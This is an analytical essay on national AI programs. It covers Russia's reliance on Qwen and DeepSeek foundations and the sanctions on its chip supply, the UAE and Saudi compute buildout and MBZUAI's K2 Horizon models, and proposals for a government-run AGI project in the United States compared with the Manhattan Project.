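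Russian businesses often choose foreign models even when a Russian one is available on the same service. On Yandex's platform for business customers, the company's own models processed only 54 percent of tokens in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen processed 21.2 percent and DeepSeek 13.5 percent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Customers may have chosen the Chinese models partly for their price.

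### Russian models with Chinese foundations

Even the 54 percent overstates Russian independence, because Yandex builds its models on Qwen. Most of its domestic rivals do the same:

| Model | Company | Starting point | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice AI | Yandex | Qwen3-235B | company's documentation |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B | company's documentation, press tests |
| Cotype | MTS | Qwen2.5-32B | press tests |
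| BerryLM | Wildberries | a Qwen model | press tests |
| GigaChat | Sberbank | own weights, design "inspired" by DeepSeek V3 | developers' statement, press tests |

Yandex says that starting from Qwen's weights cuts the time for a full training cycle roughly tenfold. T-Bank reports saving up to 90 percent of the cost, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Unlike the makers of the Hanxin chip, both companies disclosed what they had done. But scores for such models partly measure Alibaba's work, so they are weak evidence of whether Russian engineers could train a comparable model from scratch.

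GigaChat is the main candidate for a fully Russian model, but accounts of its origins differ. Dubow writes that GigaChat MAX is based on DeepSeek's code, and The Russia Program mentions reports that Sberbank further trained Chinese models. Sberbank could have used DeepSeek's published design and still trained its own weights, in which case the developers' account and Dubow's could both be true.

A law that Putin signed in July 2026 allows for this dependence. It defines "sovereign" models, which a Russian developer must control at every stage, and "national" models, which may contain foreign open-license components. According to UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, the state oil company Rosneft had objected that an earlier draft was technically unworkable because Russia lacked the computers and the Russian-language data.

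### Five explanations for the lag

Sanctions, emigration, war spending, a small capital market and political control could each leave Russia with weak models. They differ in what else they should have caused, and when:

| Cause | Expected effect | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | too few chips for experiments and large training runs | soon after February 2022 |
| Emigration | stalled teams and fewer original methods | from 2022, growing as old projects end |
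| War spending | less civilian research, more military AI | gradually after 2022 |
| Small capital market | few startups that can afford large models | before 2022, worse as training costs rise |
| Political control | bad technical choices and hidden failures | before 2022, worst where the ruler cares most |

Russia's hardware shortages fit the sanctions explanation well. Right after the invasion, TSMC stopped shipping to Russia, which left more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Russian-designed Baikal processors in Taiwan. In 2024, Russia's imports of AI-related chips were 84 percent below their prewar level, according to the Wall Street Journal's analysis of trade data. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* notes that this figure misses some shipments through third countries. But smuggling has since become harder. Novaya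 Gazeta Europe found that gray-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, so sanctions may do more damage in the next few years than they have so far.

Chinese suppliers have not made up for Russia's shortage of AI chips. Sberbank was looking for Chinese chips for GigaChat in May 2026, but Chinese manufacturers serve their domestic customers first. Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan combined capital spending of at least 250 times as much in 2026, although that covers more than AI hardware. Estimates of the combined capacity of Russia's data centers range from 1.2 to 2.6 gigawatts, most of it presumably for ordinary servers, while one xAI site near Memphis uses 1.3 gigawatts.

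A shortage of chips explains only part of Russia's lag in AI. A source close to Sberbank's AI team told Dobrynin that the bank had acquired about 9,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, between the invasion and early 2025. That is almost half of DeepSeek's reported stock, yet DeepSeek's models have been far better than Sberbank's. Neither figure is confirmed, Sberbank's chips may be slower, and the bank needs some of them to serve customers. If the figures are roughly right, DeepSeek's staff and methods explain much of the difference.

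Emigration should have most hurt projects that depended on a few specialists, such as Sberbank's image generator Kandinsky. When Sberbank launched it in 2022, the same source thought Russia could become a world leader in image generation. Many of Kandinsky's developers soon left, and one joked that almost all of Russia's best specialists in the field were now in one rented apartment in Yerevan.

Government figures suggest that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the technology workforce, left Russia in 2022. The only estimate for AI alone comes from Anna Fedosova, a Russian founder now based in Prague, who told the Wall Street Journal that 70 to 80 percent of the most talented people had gone. She may be right, but she is an emigrant herself and nobody has counted the AI specialists who left. People left in two waves, after the invasion and after the mobilization of September 2022, so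 they were mostly escaping the war and the draft. Their departure therefore gives little support to the Yugoslav prediction that scientists leave when officials interfere with their research.

The effect of war spending is harder to detect. The Atlantic Council reports cuts to civilian research since the invasion. But the economist Aleksei Kiselev points out in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) that research and development's share of GDP has barely changed since 2010. It was 0.94 percent in 2023, compared with 2.6 percent in China. Russia's low research spending therefore mostly predates the war.

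Russia's capital market was also small before 2022. In 2020 its listed companies were worth 45 percent of GDP, compared with 80 percent in China and 195 percent in the United States. In 2024 Russian AI companies attracted about $30 million in venture funding, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. The shortage of capital helps explain why Russia has no startup like Moonshot, but it explains Sberbank's difficulties less well, because a large bank can pay for research from its own profits, as DeepSeek's founder did with the profits from his hedge fund.

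Kiselev blames concentrated political power for the whole lag. He argues that weak property rights, courts that don't protect owners and the absence of political competition discourage people from building companies in Russia. This is a reasonable explanation for the shortage of private investment, but it differs from Hymans's account, in which officials damage the technical work inside a project that already has money and staff.

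### Yandex before and after the invasion

Yandex succeeded under Putin for many years. It competed with Google in the Russian search market, and in June 2022 it released YaLM 100B, a language model with 100 billion parameters trained from scratch. Its recent models start from Alibaba's weights. Russia was a personalist autocracy throughout this period, so personal rule alone can't explain the change.

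The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sanctions either, though they are the more obvious explanation. When Yandex trained YaLM, there were no open-weight models as good as Qwen is now. Cutting training time tenfold would appeal even to a company with plenty of chips. Yandex also lost staff and its foreign businesses in the same period as it lost access to hardware.

Some of the same people have succeeded outside Russia at Nebius. Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, runs the company from the Netherlands, and in 2025 it signed a multibillion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with computing power. Kiselev argues that a company based in Russia could not have won this contract because of sanctions and because foreign customers don't want Russian state agencies to access their data. But Nebius sells computing power and has not built a frontier model, so its success is only indirect evidence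 about research.

Sanctions, the wave of emigration and higher military spending all followed from Putin's decision to invade Ukraine. If a ruler whom nobody can overrule is more likely to start such a war, personalist rule is a warning sign for a country's AI program even if he never interferes in the program itself. Hymans made a similar argument about Iraq when he refused to treat Saddam's invasion of Kuwait as bad luck. But his theory concerns a different risk, and giving scientists more autonomy would not have reduced the risk of war.

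### Is there evidence of interference?

Plenty of evidence shows that politics affects what Russian chatbots may say. In May 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, attacked Yandex because its assistant Alice would not answer a question about monuments to a Ukrainian nationalist. He called its creator "a terrible coward" and hinted that the managers should be legally designated foreign agents. Journalists later found that Alice also refused to discuss Putin. Under the new law, officials must also check that sovereign and national models respect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values." Chinese developers have come close to the frontier despite similar rules.

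The best evidence of politics affecting research itself comes from Moscow State University. *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*, published by the Russian science news site T-invariant, reports that only a narrow circle may use the university's newest supercomputer, which started work in 2024 and runs only AI tasks. Even the specialists who assembled the university's first three supercomputers have no access to it. Other scientists have to use an older machine that often fails. T-invariant also reports that the FSB, Russia's security service, controls a central system for vetting civilian research.

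These reports rest largely on anonymous sources. If they are accurate, political connections decide who gets scarce equipment, and fewer independent experts can check the results. Sanctions may explain some of the secrecy, since the university reportedly obtained Nvidia chips through a Chinese company and listed them under an invented brand. The reports don't describe Tikhonova overruling anyone's technical choices. The new faculty's head, Ivan Oseledets, is a mathematician who also runs a research institute.

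Little public evidence suggests that officials have dictated how Sberbank or Yandex should train their models. No known order resembles Hussein Kamel's 45-day deadline, and Putin's instruction to work with China left the methods open. Engineers in Russia have good reason not to talk to reporters, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that such interference is rare.

The record also only partly supports the prediction that a ruler without independent vetting will be deceived. Sergey Boyarsky, head of the information policy committee in the lower house of parliament, described the AI race as a contest between China, the United States and Russia. But Gref said publicly in 2025 that most Russian industries were "millions of light years away from AI," and Vedyakhin admitted that the gap in computing power would probably grow. Unlike in Saddam's Iraq, bad news was openly available, both in these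 statements and in the estimate of a three-to-five-year lag and Rosneft's objections.

### Drones built from imported parts

Russia has done much better in military AI. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but they found a computer powerful enough to recognize targets. The drones also seem to coordinate in groups using visual markings. They have caused civilian casualties, and their autonomy does not mean that they choose targets well.

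The V2U carries a small Nvidia computer, and its other parts come from abroad too. CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems. American companies made about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory, while China supplied less than 9 percent of all components. By contrast, the Wall Street Journal found that 92 percent of Russia's imports of advanced chips in 2024 came from China and Hong Kong. The two analyses cover different products, but many American parts probably also reach Russia through Chinese sellers.

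Engineers outside the official arms industry developed some of the most successful systems. Civilian engineers and volunteers built early versions of the Molniya drone in small workshops, and the state paid for mass production only after the drone had worked in battle. Private drone schools pass soldiers' complaints back to designers. Sokolov says Rubicon, a drone unit the defense minister set up, works like a startup. In these projects, engineers choose their methods, the front line provides quick tests, and the state pays for what works.

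This organization resembles what Hymans recommends, and it exists under a personalist ruler who cares intensely about the result. Russian drones are therefore evidence against any theory that personal rule ruins complex technical work in general, much as Iraq's missiles were for Kampani. They are compatible with the narrower claim that engineers do better when officials don't interfere with their methods.

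Drone AI may also be easier to build than a frontier language model. A drone needs a small model that recognizes vehicles and terrain, which Russian developers can adapt from published work. It runs on a cheap commercial computer that smugglers can deliver in small batches, whereas a frontier model requires thousands of advanced chips working together. Sanctions alone could therefore explain much of the gap between Russia's drones and its language models, even if both were equally well managed. The new AI headquarters may help separate the two explanations. If it starts choosing drone designs from Moscow and progress slows while the supply of parts holds steady, management will be the more likely explanation.

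## Buying AI capacity in the Gulf monarchies

Russian companies have engineers but can hardly buy advanced chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, by contrast, can pay for very large data centers and have American permission to import chips, but they started with few AI researchers of their own. Their programs therefore test whether a ruler can buy AI capacity that his country's institutions have not produced.

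### Who is in charge

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, plays a leading role in much of the country's AI effort. He controls G42, the AI company leading the country's largest data center project, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He also chairs MGX, a fund Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to invest in AI, including in American companies such as OpenAI.

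Two research organizations make most of the Emirati models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded research center, develops the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) develops the K2 models and, with two companies, the Arabic-language Jais models. *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that MBZUAI founded a separate institute for this work in May 2025, with offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris.

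Saudi Arabia has put most of its AI effort into one company, Humain. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 and chairs both the company and its majority owner, the Public Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund. In November 2026 the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of the other 49 percent for $2.6 billion, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). That price values Humain at about $5.3 billion.

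Few people in either country could overrule these two men, but whether they overrule their engineers matters more for Hymans's theory. Neither man is known to have chosen a training method or set a deadline for a model. This is weak evidence that they have given no such orders, because employees have little reason to tell reporters about them.

### What the Gulf states have built

| Model family | Developer | Starting point |
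|---|---|---|
| Falcon (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute | from scratch |
| Jais 1 (2023) | MBZUAI and partners | from scratch |
| Jais-adapted (2024) | MBZUAI and partners | Meta's Llama 2 |
| ALLaM (2024) | Saudi Data and AI Authority | mainly Llama 2 |
| K2-V2 (2025) | MBZUAI | from scratch |
| Jais 2 | MBZUAI and partners | from scratch |
| K2 Horizon (2026) | MBZUAI | from scratch, partly on text by other models |
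| Jais 3 (2026) | MBZUAI and partners | K2 Horizon |

Falcon had the strongest debut. In 2023 it matched or beat models from Meta and Google on several measures, as Angela Zhang noted in Project Syndicate in arguing for an authoritarian advantage. The largest Falcon model that year had 180 billion parameters, but the Falcon-H1 models of 2025 had at most 34 billion, so the institute had moved toward smaller models while the leading companies were training much larger ones.

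The Jais models have a narrower purpose, which is to serve Arabic speakers. MBZUAI builds them with the American chip company Cerebras and with Inception, a G42 company. More than 400 million people use Arabic, but *Jais 3* (2026), the developers' technical report, describes the language as poorly served by open models, especially in its spoken dialects. The newest Jais models score 9 to 35 points higher on Arabic tests than the K2 Horizon models they are built on, and the developers consider the largest one competitive in Arabic with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. A Gulf state can therefore have a very good model for its own citizens without reaching the frontier.

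Saudi Arabia's ALLaM is also mainly an Arabic model. Its developers expanded the vocabulary of existing models and trained them further on Arabic and English. This is a sensible way to get an Arabic assistant, but weak evidence that Saudi engineers could train a large model from scratch.

K2 Horizon is the Gulf's most serious attempt at a leading general model. The largest of its six models has 375 billion parameters. It scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September 2026, 30 points above its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. If these scores come from the same version of the index, K2 Horizon was clearly behind the leaders but much closer to them than its predecessor had been.

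The developers' own tests had similar results. *K2-Horizon* (2026), their technical report, compares the largest model with four open-weight rivals and ranks it first or second on most tests of coding and multi-step tasks. But GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat it on 14 of the 17 measures where both have scores. GLM-5.2 has twice as many parameters, which explains some of the difference. Size can't explain why a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters beat K2 Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model on seven of nine measures.

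The comparison also leaves out Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July. MBZUAI's researchers knew about that model, because they used it to produce examples for K2 Horizon's final training.

### How much of K2 Horizon is Emirati

MBZUAI trained K2 Horizon's weights from scratch, unlike Yandex, which starts from Alibaba's. But MBZUAI relied heavily on distillation, or training on other models' output. The team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the main training stage. Much of it came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, including solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems. The examples for the last stage came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. K2 Horizon's quality therefore partly reflects the work of Chinese and American companies.

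Even so, the team had to do a lot that it could not copy. During the largest model's main training stage, the measured error kept jumping, and the run went back to an earlier saved copy 40 times. The team also found that small experiments could mislead it about what data to use. Of three data mixes, the one that worked best in models with 1.5 billion parameters was, according to the team's forecasts, the worst for a model with 32 billion. Somebody at MBZUAI knew not to simply choose the mix that did best in the small models, which is the kind of judgment that makes experienced researchers valuable.

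Much of that experience came from abroad. The technical report lists Zhengzhong Liu and Eric Xing as the project's leaders, and Xing was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University before he became MBZUAI's president. The UAE has therefore bought the ability to train a large model from scratch, which is more than Libya got from its centrifuges, but it does not yet lead in any area except Arabic.

### Chip licenses and the Stargate campus

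In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States, with G42 leading a group of American partners. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

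According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

Much less computing capacity is running than the announcements suggest. In June 2026 the first phase was due to start operating before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that by early December, G42's data center company Khazna had finished two buildings with room for 200 megawatts of computing and was beginning to test their equipment. These buildings, which make up a fifth of Stargate UAE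 and 4 percent of the planned campus, were not yet in regular use. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, adds that Khazna was about to deliver another 100 megawatts in the emirate of Ajman.

Electricity supply could also become a limit. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

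Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia systems, or about 27,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that installation was due to begin in the last quarter of 2026 and continue in 2027. That month Humain was still looking for a contractor to build a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

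In November a Saudi state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides this into $293 million for GPUs, enough for about 25 megawatts, and $373 million for grid connections that could serve up to 1 gigawatt. The loan would therefore pay for connections that could serve up to forty times as much computing as its chips would provide. This may be sensible, because substations take years to build and chips lose value quickly in storage. But Humain could be left with expensive connections it doesn't use if the data centers are not built.

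### Whose computers are they?

A count of chips in the Gulf would combine machines that have very different owners and users.

| Computing capacity | Owner or builder | Main users | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and their customers | commissioning |
| 84 MW of Nvidia systems | Humain | 50 MW for an unnamed American customer | installation due to begin |
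| Amazon's data centers in the UAE | Amazon | Amazon's customers | disrupted by war damage |
| Cluster for K2 Horizon | shared with other work | MBZUAI's researchers | in use |

Humain's American customer would get about 60 percent of the new Nvidia capacity, based on figures in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The first customer for Humain's planned campus at Neom is also a foreign company, Nebius, which grew out of Yandex's former Dutch parent, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Combs (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that Amazon is also about to open its own cloud region in Saudi Arabia.

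Gulf researchers need only a small part of this capacity. Training a model takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter used to process that token. By that rule, the main training stages of all six K2 Horizon models together took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Humain's 27,000 planned GPUs could do that in about ten days, even if they were no faster than an H100 and reached only 40 percent of their peak speed. Running experiments and generating synthetic text also take a lot of computing, but even ten times as many operations would take only about 100 days.

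A shortage of chips probably isn't what keeps Gulf models behind the frontier today, though it could become one reason if MBZUAI tried to match the leading labs' largest training runs. For now the Gulf states are mostly building a rental business, which could succeed even if their own researchers never produce a leading model. This makes mismanagement less damaging than it was in nuclear programs, because Humain can rent out GPUs that its own staff can't use well.

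### Does foreign help need good management?

The Gulf programs rely on foreign help for almost everything, so they should be a good test of Hymans's claim that badly run projects gain much less from such help. The UAE and Saudi Arabia buy similar chips from the same American companies, yet only the UAE has a general model within about ten points of the leaders. The UAE's earlier start could explain this gap. It appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017, eight years before Saudi Arabia founded Humain, so a comparison will be fairer around 2030.

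Falcon and K2 both had money from the Emirati state, but Falcon's models got smaller while K2 improved quickly. If officials had interfered at the Technology Innovation Institute, which develops Falcon, and left K2's institute alone, this would be strong evidence for Hymans's argument. Nobody has documented such a difference, and the Technology Innovation Institute may have decided that small, efficient models were more useful.

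The K2 project looks well managed by Hymans's standards. Scientists lead it, they seem to choose their own methods, and they have had enough money to try again after a disappointing model. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier model, highlights that it outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had released more than a year before. A private investor might have stopped funding the project then, but MBZUAI released K2 Horizon nine months later.

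The best argument for the Gulf approach is that a ruler who knows his country lacks experts may be more willing to defer to the ones he hires. He can pay them well, wait years for a result and rely on foreign managers and public tests to judge what works. Oil money also frees researchers from having to find customers. K2's success suggests that a state with weak domestic institutions can still get competent AI research. But it doesn't show that good management was necessary, because the Gulf has no documented case of a badly managed project with the same help.

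### Who checks the work, and who stays

Perón hired a foreign physicist whose work nobody in Argentina could check. MBZUAI's models are much easier to check. The university has published K2 Horizon's weights, code, training logs and 380 saved copies from different stages of training, so outsiders can test the model and trace how it developed. A day after the release, Cornelißen noticed that the promised training data was missing. The November technical report lists 21.6 terabytes of it.

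Outsiders have much less information about data centers. Most reports of their progress come from G42 and Humain, which benefit from appearing to be on schedule. Aerial images can show that a building is finished, but not what share of its chips are doing useful work.

It is harder to tell whether foreign staff will stay. Liu and Xing were the contacts for K2-V2 in December 2025 and still led K2 Horizon eleven months later. But three of the engineers who built Falcon's first models, Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, left and founded the company Adaptive ML in Paris in 2023. Their departure may have contributed to Falcon's retreat from large models, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

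A Gulf ruler can't do what Hymans would advise and appeal to the national pride of a French or Chinese engineer. He has to offer money, computers and interesting research, which other employers can offer too. MBZUAI's offices in Paris and Silicon Valley make recruitment easier because researchers don't have to move to Abu Dhabi, but they also make it easier to quit, since an employee in California can join OpenAI without moving.

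### What others can take away

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 showed how quickly a ruler's plans can change. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising its plans. Four people familiar with the matter said the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were also considering building some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

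Moving the buildings is a reasonable response to missiles and is unrelated to interference in research. But the same few people could also redirect the money to air defense or another project. Saudi Arabia scaled back Neom, the crown prince's planned city of the future, where Humain plans to build its campus. Researchers at a university or company that depends on one patron have little protection if he loses interest.

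The American government has even more power over the program. It can refuse new chip licenses or attach new conditions, and the Gulf states could not easily turn to China, because they have promised to cut AI ties with it and Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand at home. Renting the machines to Chinese companies instead would fall under the American licensing rule of November 2026.

If the UAE lost all of this at once, it could still use the chips it owns until they became obsolete, and it would keep K2 Horizon's published weights and code, which nobody can withdraw. Students and junior staff who had learned to train models might also stay. But MBZUAI built K2 Horizon partly with text from the newest Chinese and American open-weight models. If the companies behind those models stopped releasing weights, MBZUAI's researchers would have to find more of the improvements themselves, and their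 published work so far does not show whether they could.

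## Proposals for government-run AGI projects in democracies

No democracy has yet put its frontier AI development under government control, so the evidence is limited to proposals, smaller government programs and the history of the Manhattan Project, which most of the proposals cite. A US government project would start with the leading AI companies already in the country, whereas the Gulf monarchies import most of the chips and many of the people their AI programs need. Courts, legislators and voters could also restrain the officials in charge of a US project.

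### The main designs

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on competition with China, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress*. According to MeriTalk, the commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a Pentagon "DX rating," which obliges suppliers to fill a project's orders before others. The recommendation does not cover how the program would be managed. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* objects that the commission called for a race on "threadbare evidence." The Tribune reports that the commission put a 2025 recommendation on the technology race in a classified annex, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the evidence has improved.

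Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might work for the Pentagon as contractors, much as Boeing does. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, but he also argues that startups can't protect their models from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should control such a powerful weapon. In December 2026 the leading American companies were still competing with one another.

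In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes ways to make a government-run AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether a government should centralize AGI development. Under this proposal, Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or block large training runs and uses of new models. Before each new stage, the technical teams would have to show the board that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but a longer halt would need approval from more senior people.

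In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, buy more chips only if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven properties and ranks the allied project first on five (including safety and legitimacy), second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, which he offers as a contribution to an open debate. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter program, which he acknowledges is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

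In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo moon program, which was public and led by civilians, to the Manhattan Project as a model. They want the government to pay for education, energy, safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect. By their estimate, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, a share equal to about $100 billion today. That is only about twice what OpenAI alone has committed to computing in 2026, so a government with that budget could not simply outspend the companies.

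### How the Manhattan Project worked

The American government started its atomic bomb project slowly. Enrico Fermi, who later led the construction of the first nuclear reactor, waited months for $6,000 of research money. When the British government concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, the responsible American committee ignored its report for months, according to Situational Awareness. The full project began only at the end of 1941.

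The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. Los Alamos received about 4 percent of that, while most of the money went to plants for making enriched uranium and plutonium. Nobody knew in 1942 which production method would work, so the project's leaders paid for several. One uranium plant separated atoms with magnets, and another pushed uranium gas through porous barriers. The leaders dropped centrifuges in 1942 and added a third process, which used heat, in 1944. None of these plants worked well enough alone, so engineers passed partly enriched uranium from one to the next. The project also built reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium.

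Los Alamos also worked on two kinds of bomb. The simpler one fired one piece of metal into another, like a gun. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from the big reactors would start reacting before the pieces had fully met, which would make the explosion very weak. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, canceled the plutonium gun in July and reorganized the laboratory around implosion, which a small group had been studying since 1943. He could give up on a failing design quickly because he already had people working on another.

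General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project for the army. He chose the sites and contractors, set the schedule, and had first claim on scarce materials. But he didn't control everything. When the army planned to put the scientists at Los Alamos in uniform, some of the physicists it most wanted refused, so the staff remained civilians under a contract with the University of California.

Groves did overrule scientists at times. Physicists in Chicago had designed the plutonium reactors and wanted to direct their construction, but he gave the job to the chemical company DuPont. DuPont's engineers left room for about a third more fuel than the physicists had asked for, despite complaints about the delay. When the first large reactor started up in September 1944, it unexpectedly shut down because one product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. Adding fuel in the extra space solved the problem.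 Groves had replaced one group of experts with another and let them use their judgment, whereas Hussein Kamel set a 45-day deadline himself.

The participants disagreed most about secrecy. Groves wanted each person to know only what his job required, a policy known as compartmentalization. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned after about six weeks, largely because of this policy. The physicist Leo Szilard said it had delayed the bomb considerably. Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly meeting where scientists from different groups could discuss the whole problem.

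The physicist Richard Feynman later described how secrecy had created a danger at the uranium plants in Tennessee. The staff did not know that storing too much of the uranium together, especially in water, could start a chain reaction. They changed their methods only after Los Alamos insisted on explaining the physics to them. Compartmentalization did not stop Klaus Fuchs from spying for the Soviet Union.

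Secrecy also kept the project's scientists from properly reconsidering its purpose. Many had joined because they feared a German bomb, but Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb effort, but almost everyone else stayed. Security officials questioned Rotblat and told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving with colleagues.

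The Manhattan Project therefore shows that a democracy can run a fast, secret, military project without taking technical judgment away from experts, but it is only one case. The United States was at war and rich enough to pay for methods that might fail, and many of Europe's best physicists had recently fled there. The government also didn't have to take over successful companies. In a column for Caixin in October 2026, the historian Adam Tooze points out that AI came from private search engine and advertising businesses. A government AGI project would start by reorganizing teams that already work well.

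### Choosing an approach and giving it up

The designs differ in who would choose a technical approach and who could end it.

| Design | Who chooses the approach | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's crash program | not specified | Congress, by cutting funds |
| Merger of the laboratories | leaders of the merged project | government chain of command |
| Centralized project with a board | project leaders | staff briefly, then the board; also the president |
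| Allied partnership | companies and governments, with the US deciding | sponsors, before each new cluster |
| Apollo-style program | several research groups | not specified |

Merging the companies could reduce the variety of approaches. If four companies each have an independent 30 percent chance of choosing a method that leads nowhere, the chance that all four fail is less than 1 percent (0.3⁴), while a merged project that backs a single method has a 30 percent chance of failing. Real companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their mistakes are not independent, and the advantage of keeping them separate is smaller. A merged project could also keep rival teams, as the Manhattan Project did, but its director would have to resist combining them too early. Japan's planners narrowed their options too early when they committed the Fifth Generation project to logic programming.

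Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a separate team for each line of safety research, because nobody knows which will work. She gives much less detail about research that makes models more capable. The board would judge whether a training run was dangerous, but not whether it was a waste of money, so the project's leaders would probably have to decide when to abandon a safe but unproductive method, even one they had chosen themselves.

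Belfield's plan is better on this point because the sponsors would have to approve each new computing cluster, roughly every one to two years. If a model disappointed them, the next approval would be an obvious time to stop or change direction. But this check would weaken in the plan's later stages, when chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the partnership. The sponsors would then have no private rivals at the frontier to compare the partnership with, and they could easily mistake slow progress for a hard problem.

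### Staff, secrecy and bad news

Situational Awareness predicts that researchers in a government project will accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave." Belfield writes that staff in a high-security project might need American citizenship and permission to attend foreign conferences, and would work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. He expects such rules to severely affect hiring, retention and the speed of research.

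Citizenship rules could be especially harmful because many researchers at American laboratories came from China. Some may have since become American citizens, but a project that excluded the rest would push them toward other countries, including China. Researchers inside the project would also have fewer employers to choose from. A researcher who dislikes her manager at OpenAI can go to Anthropic, but if the companies had merged, she would have to leave the field or the country. Researchers would lose much of the protection that a competitive job market gives their professional autonomy.

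Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. Belfield blames secrecy for several Cold War panics, including an American belief that the Soviet Union had far more bombers than it did. The sponsors of a secret AGI project would depend on its staff to report problems.

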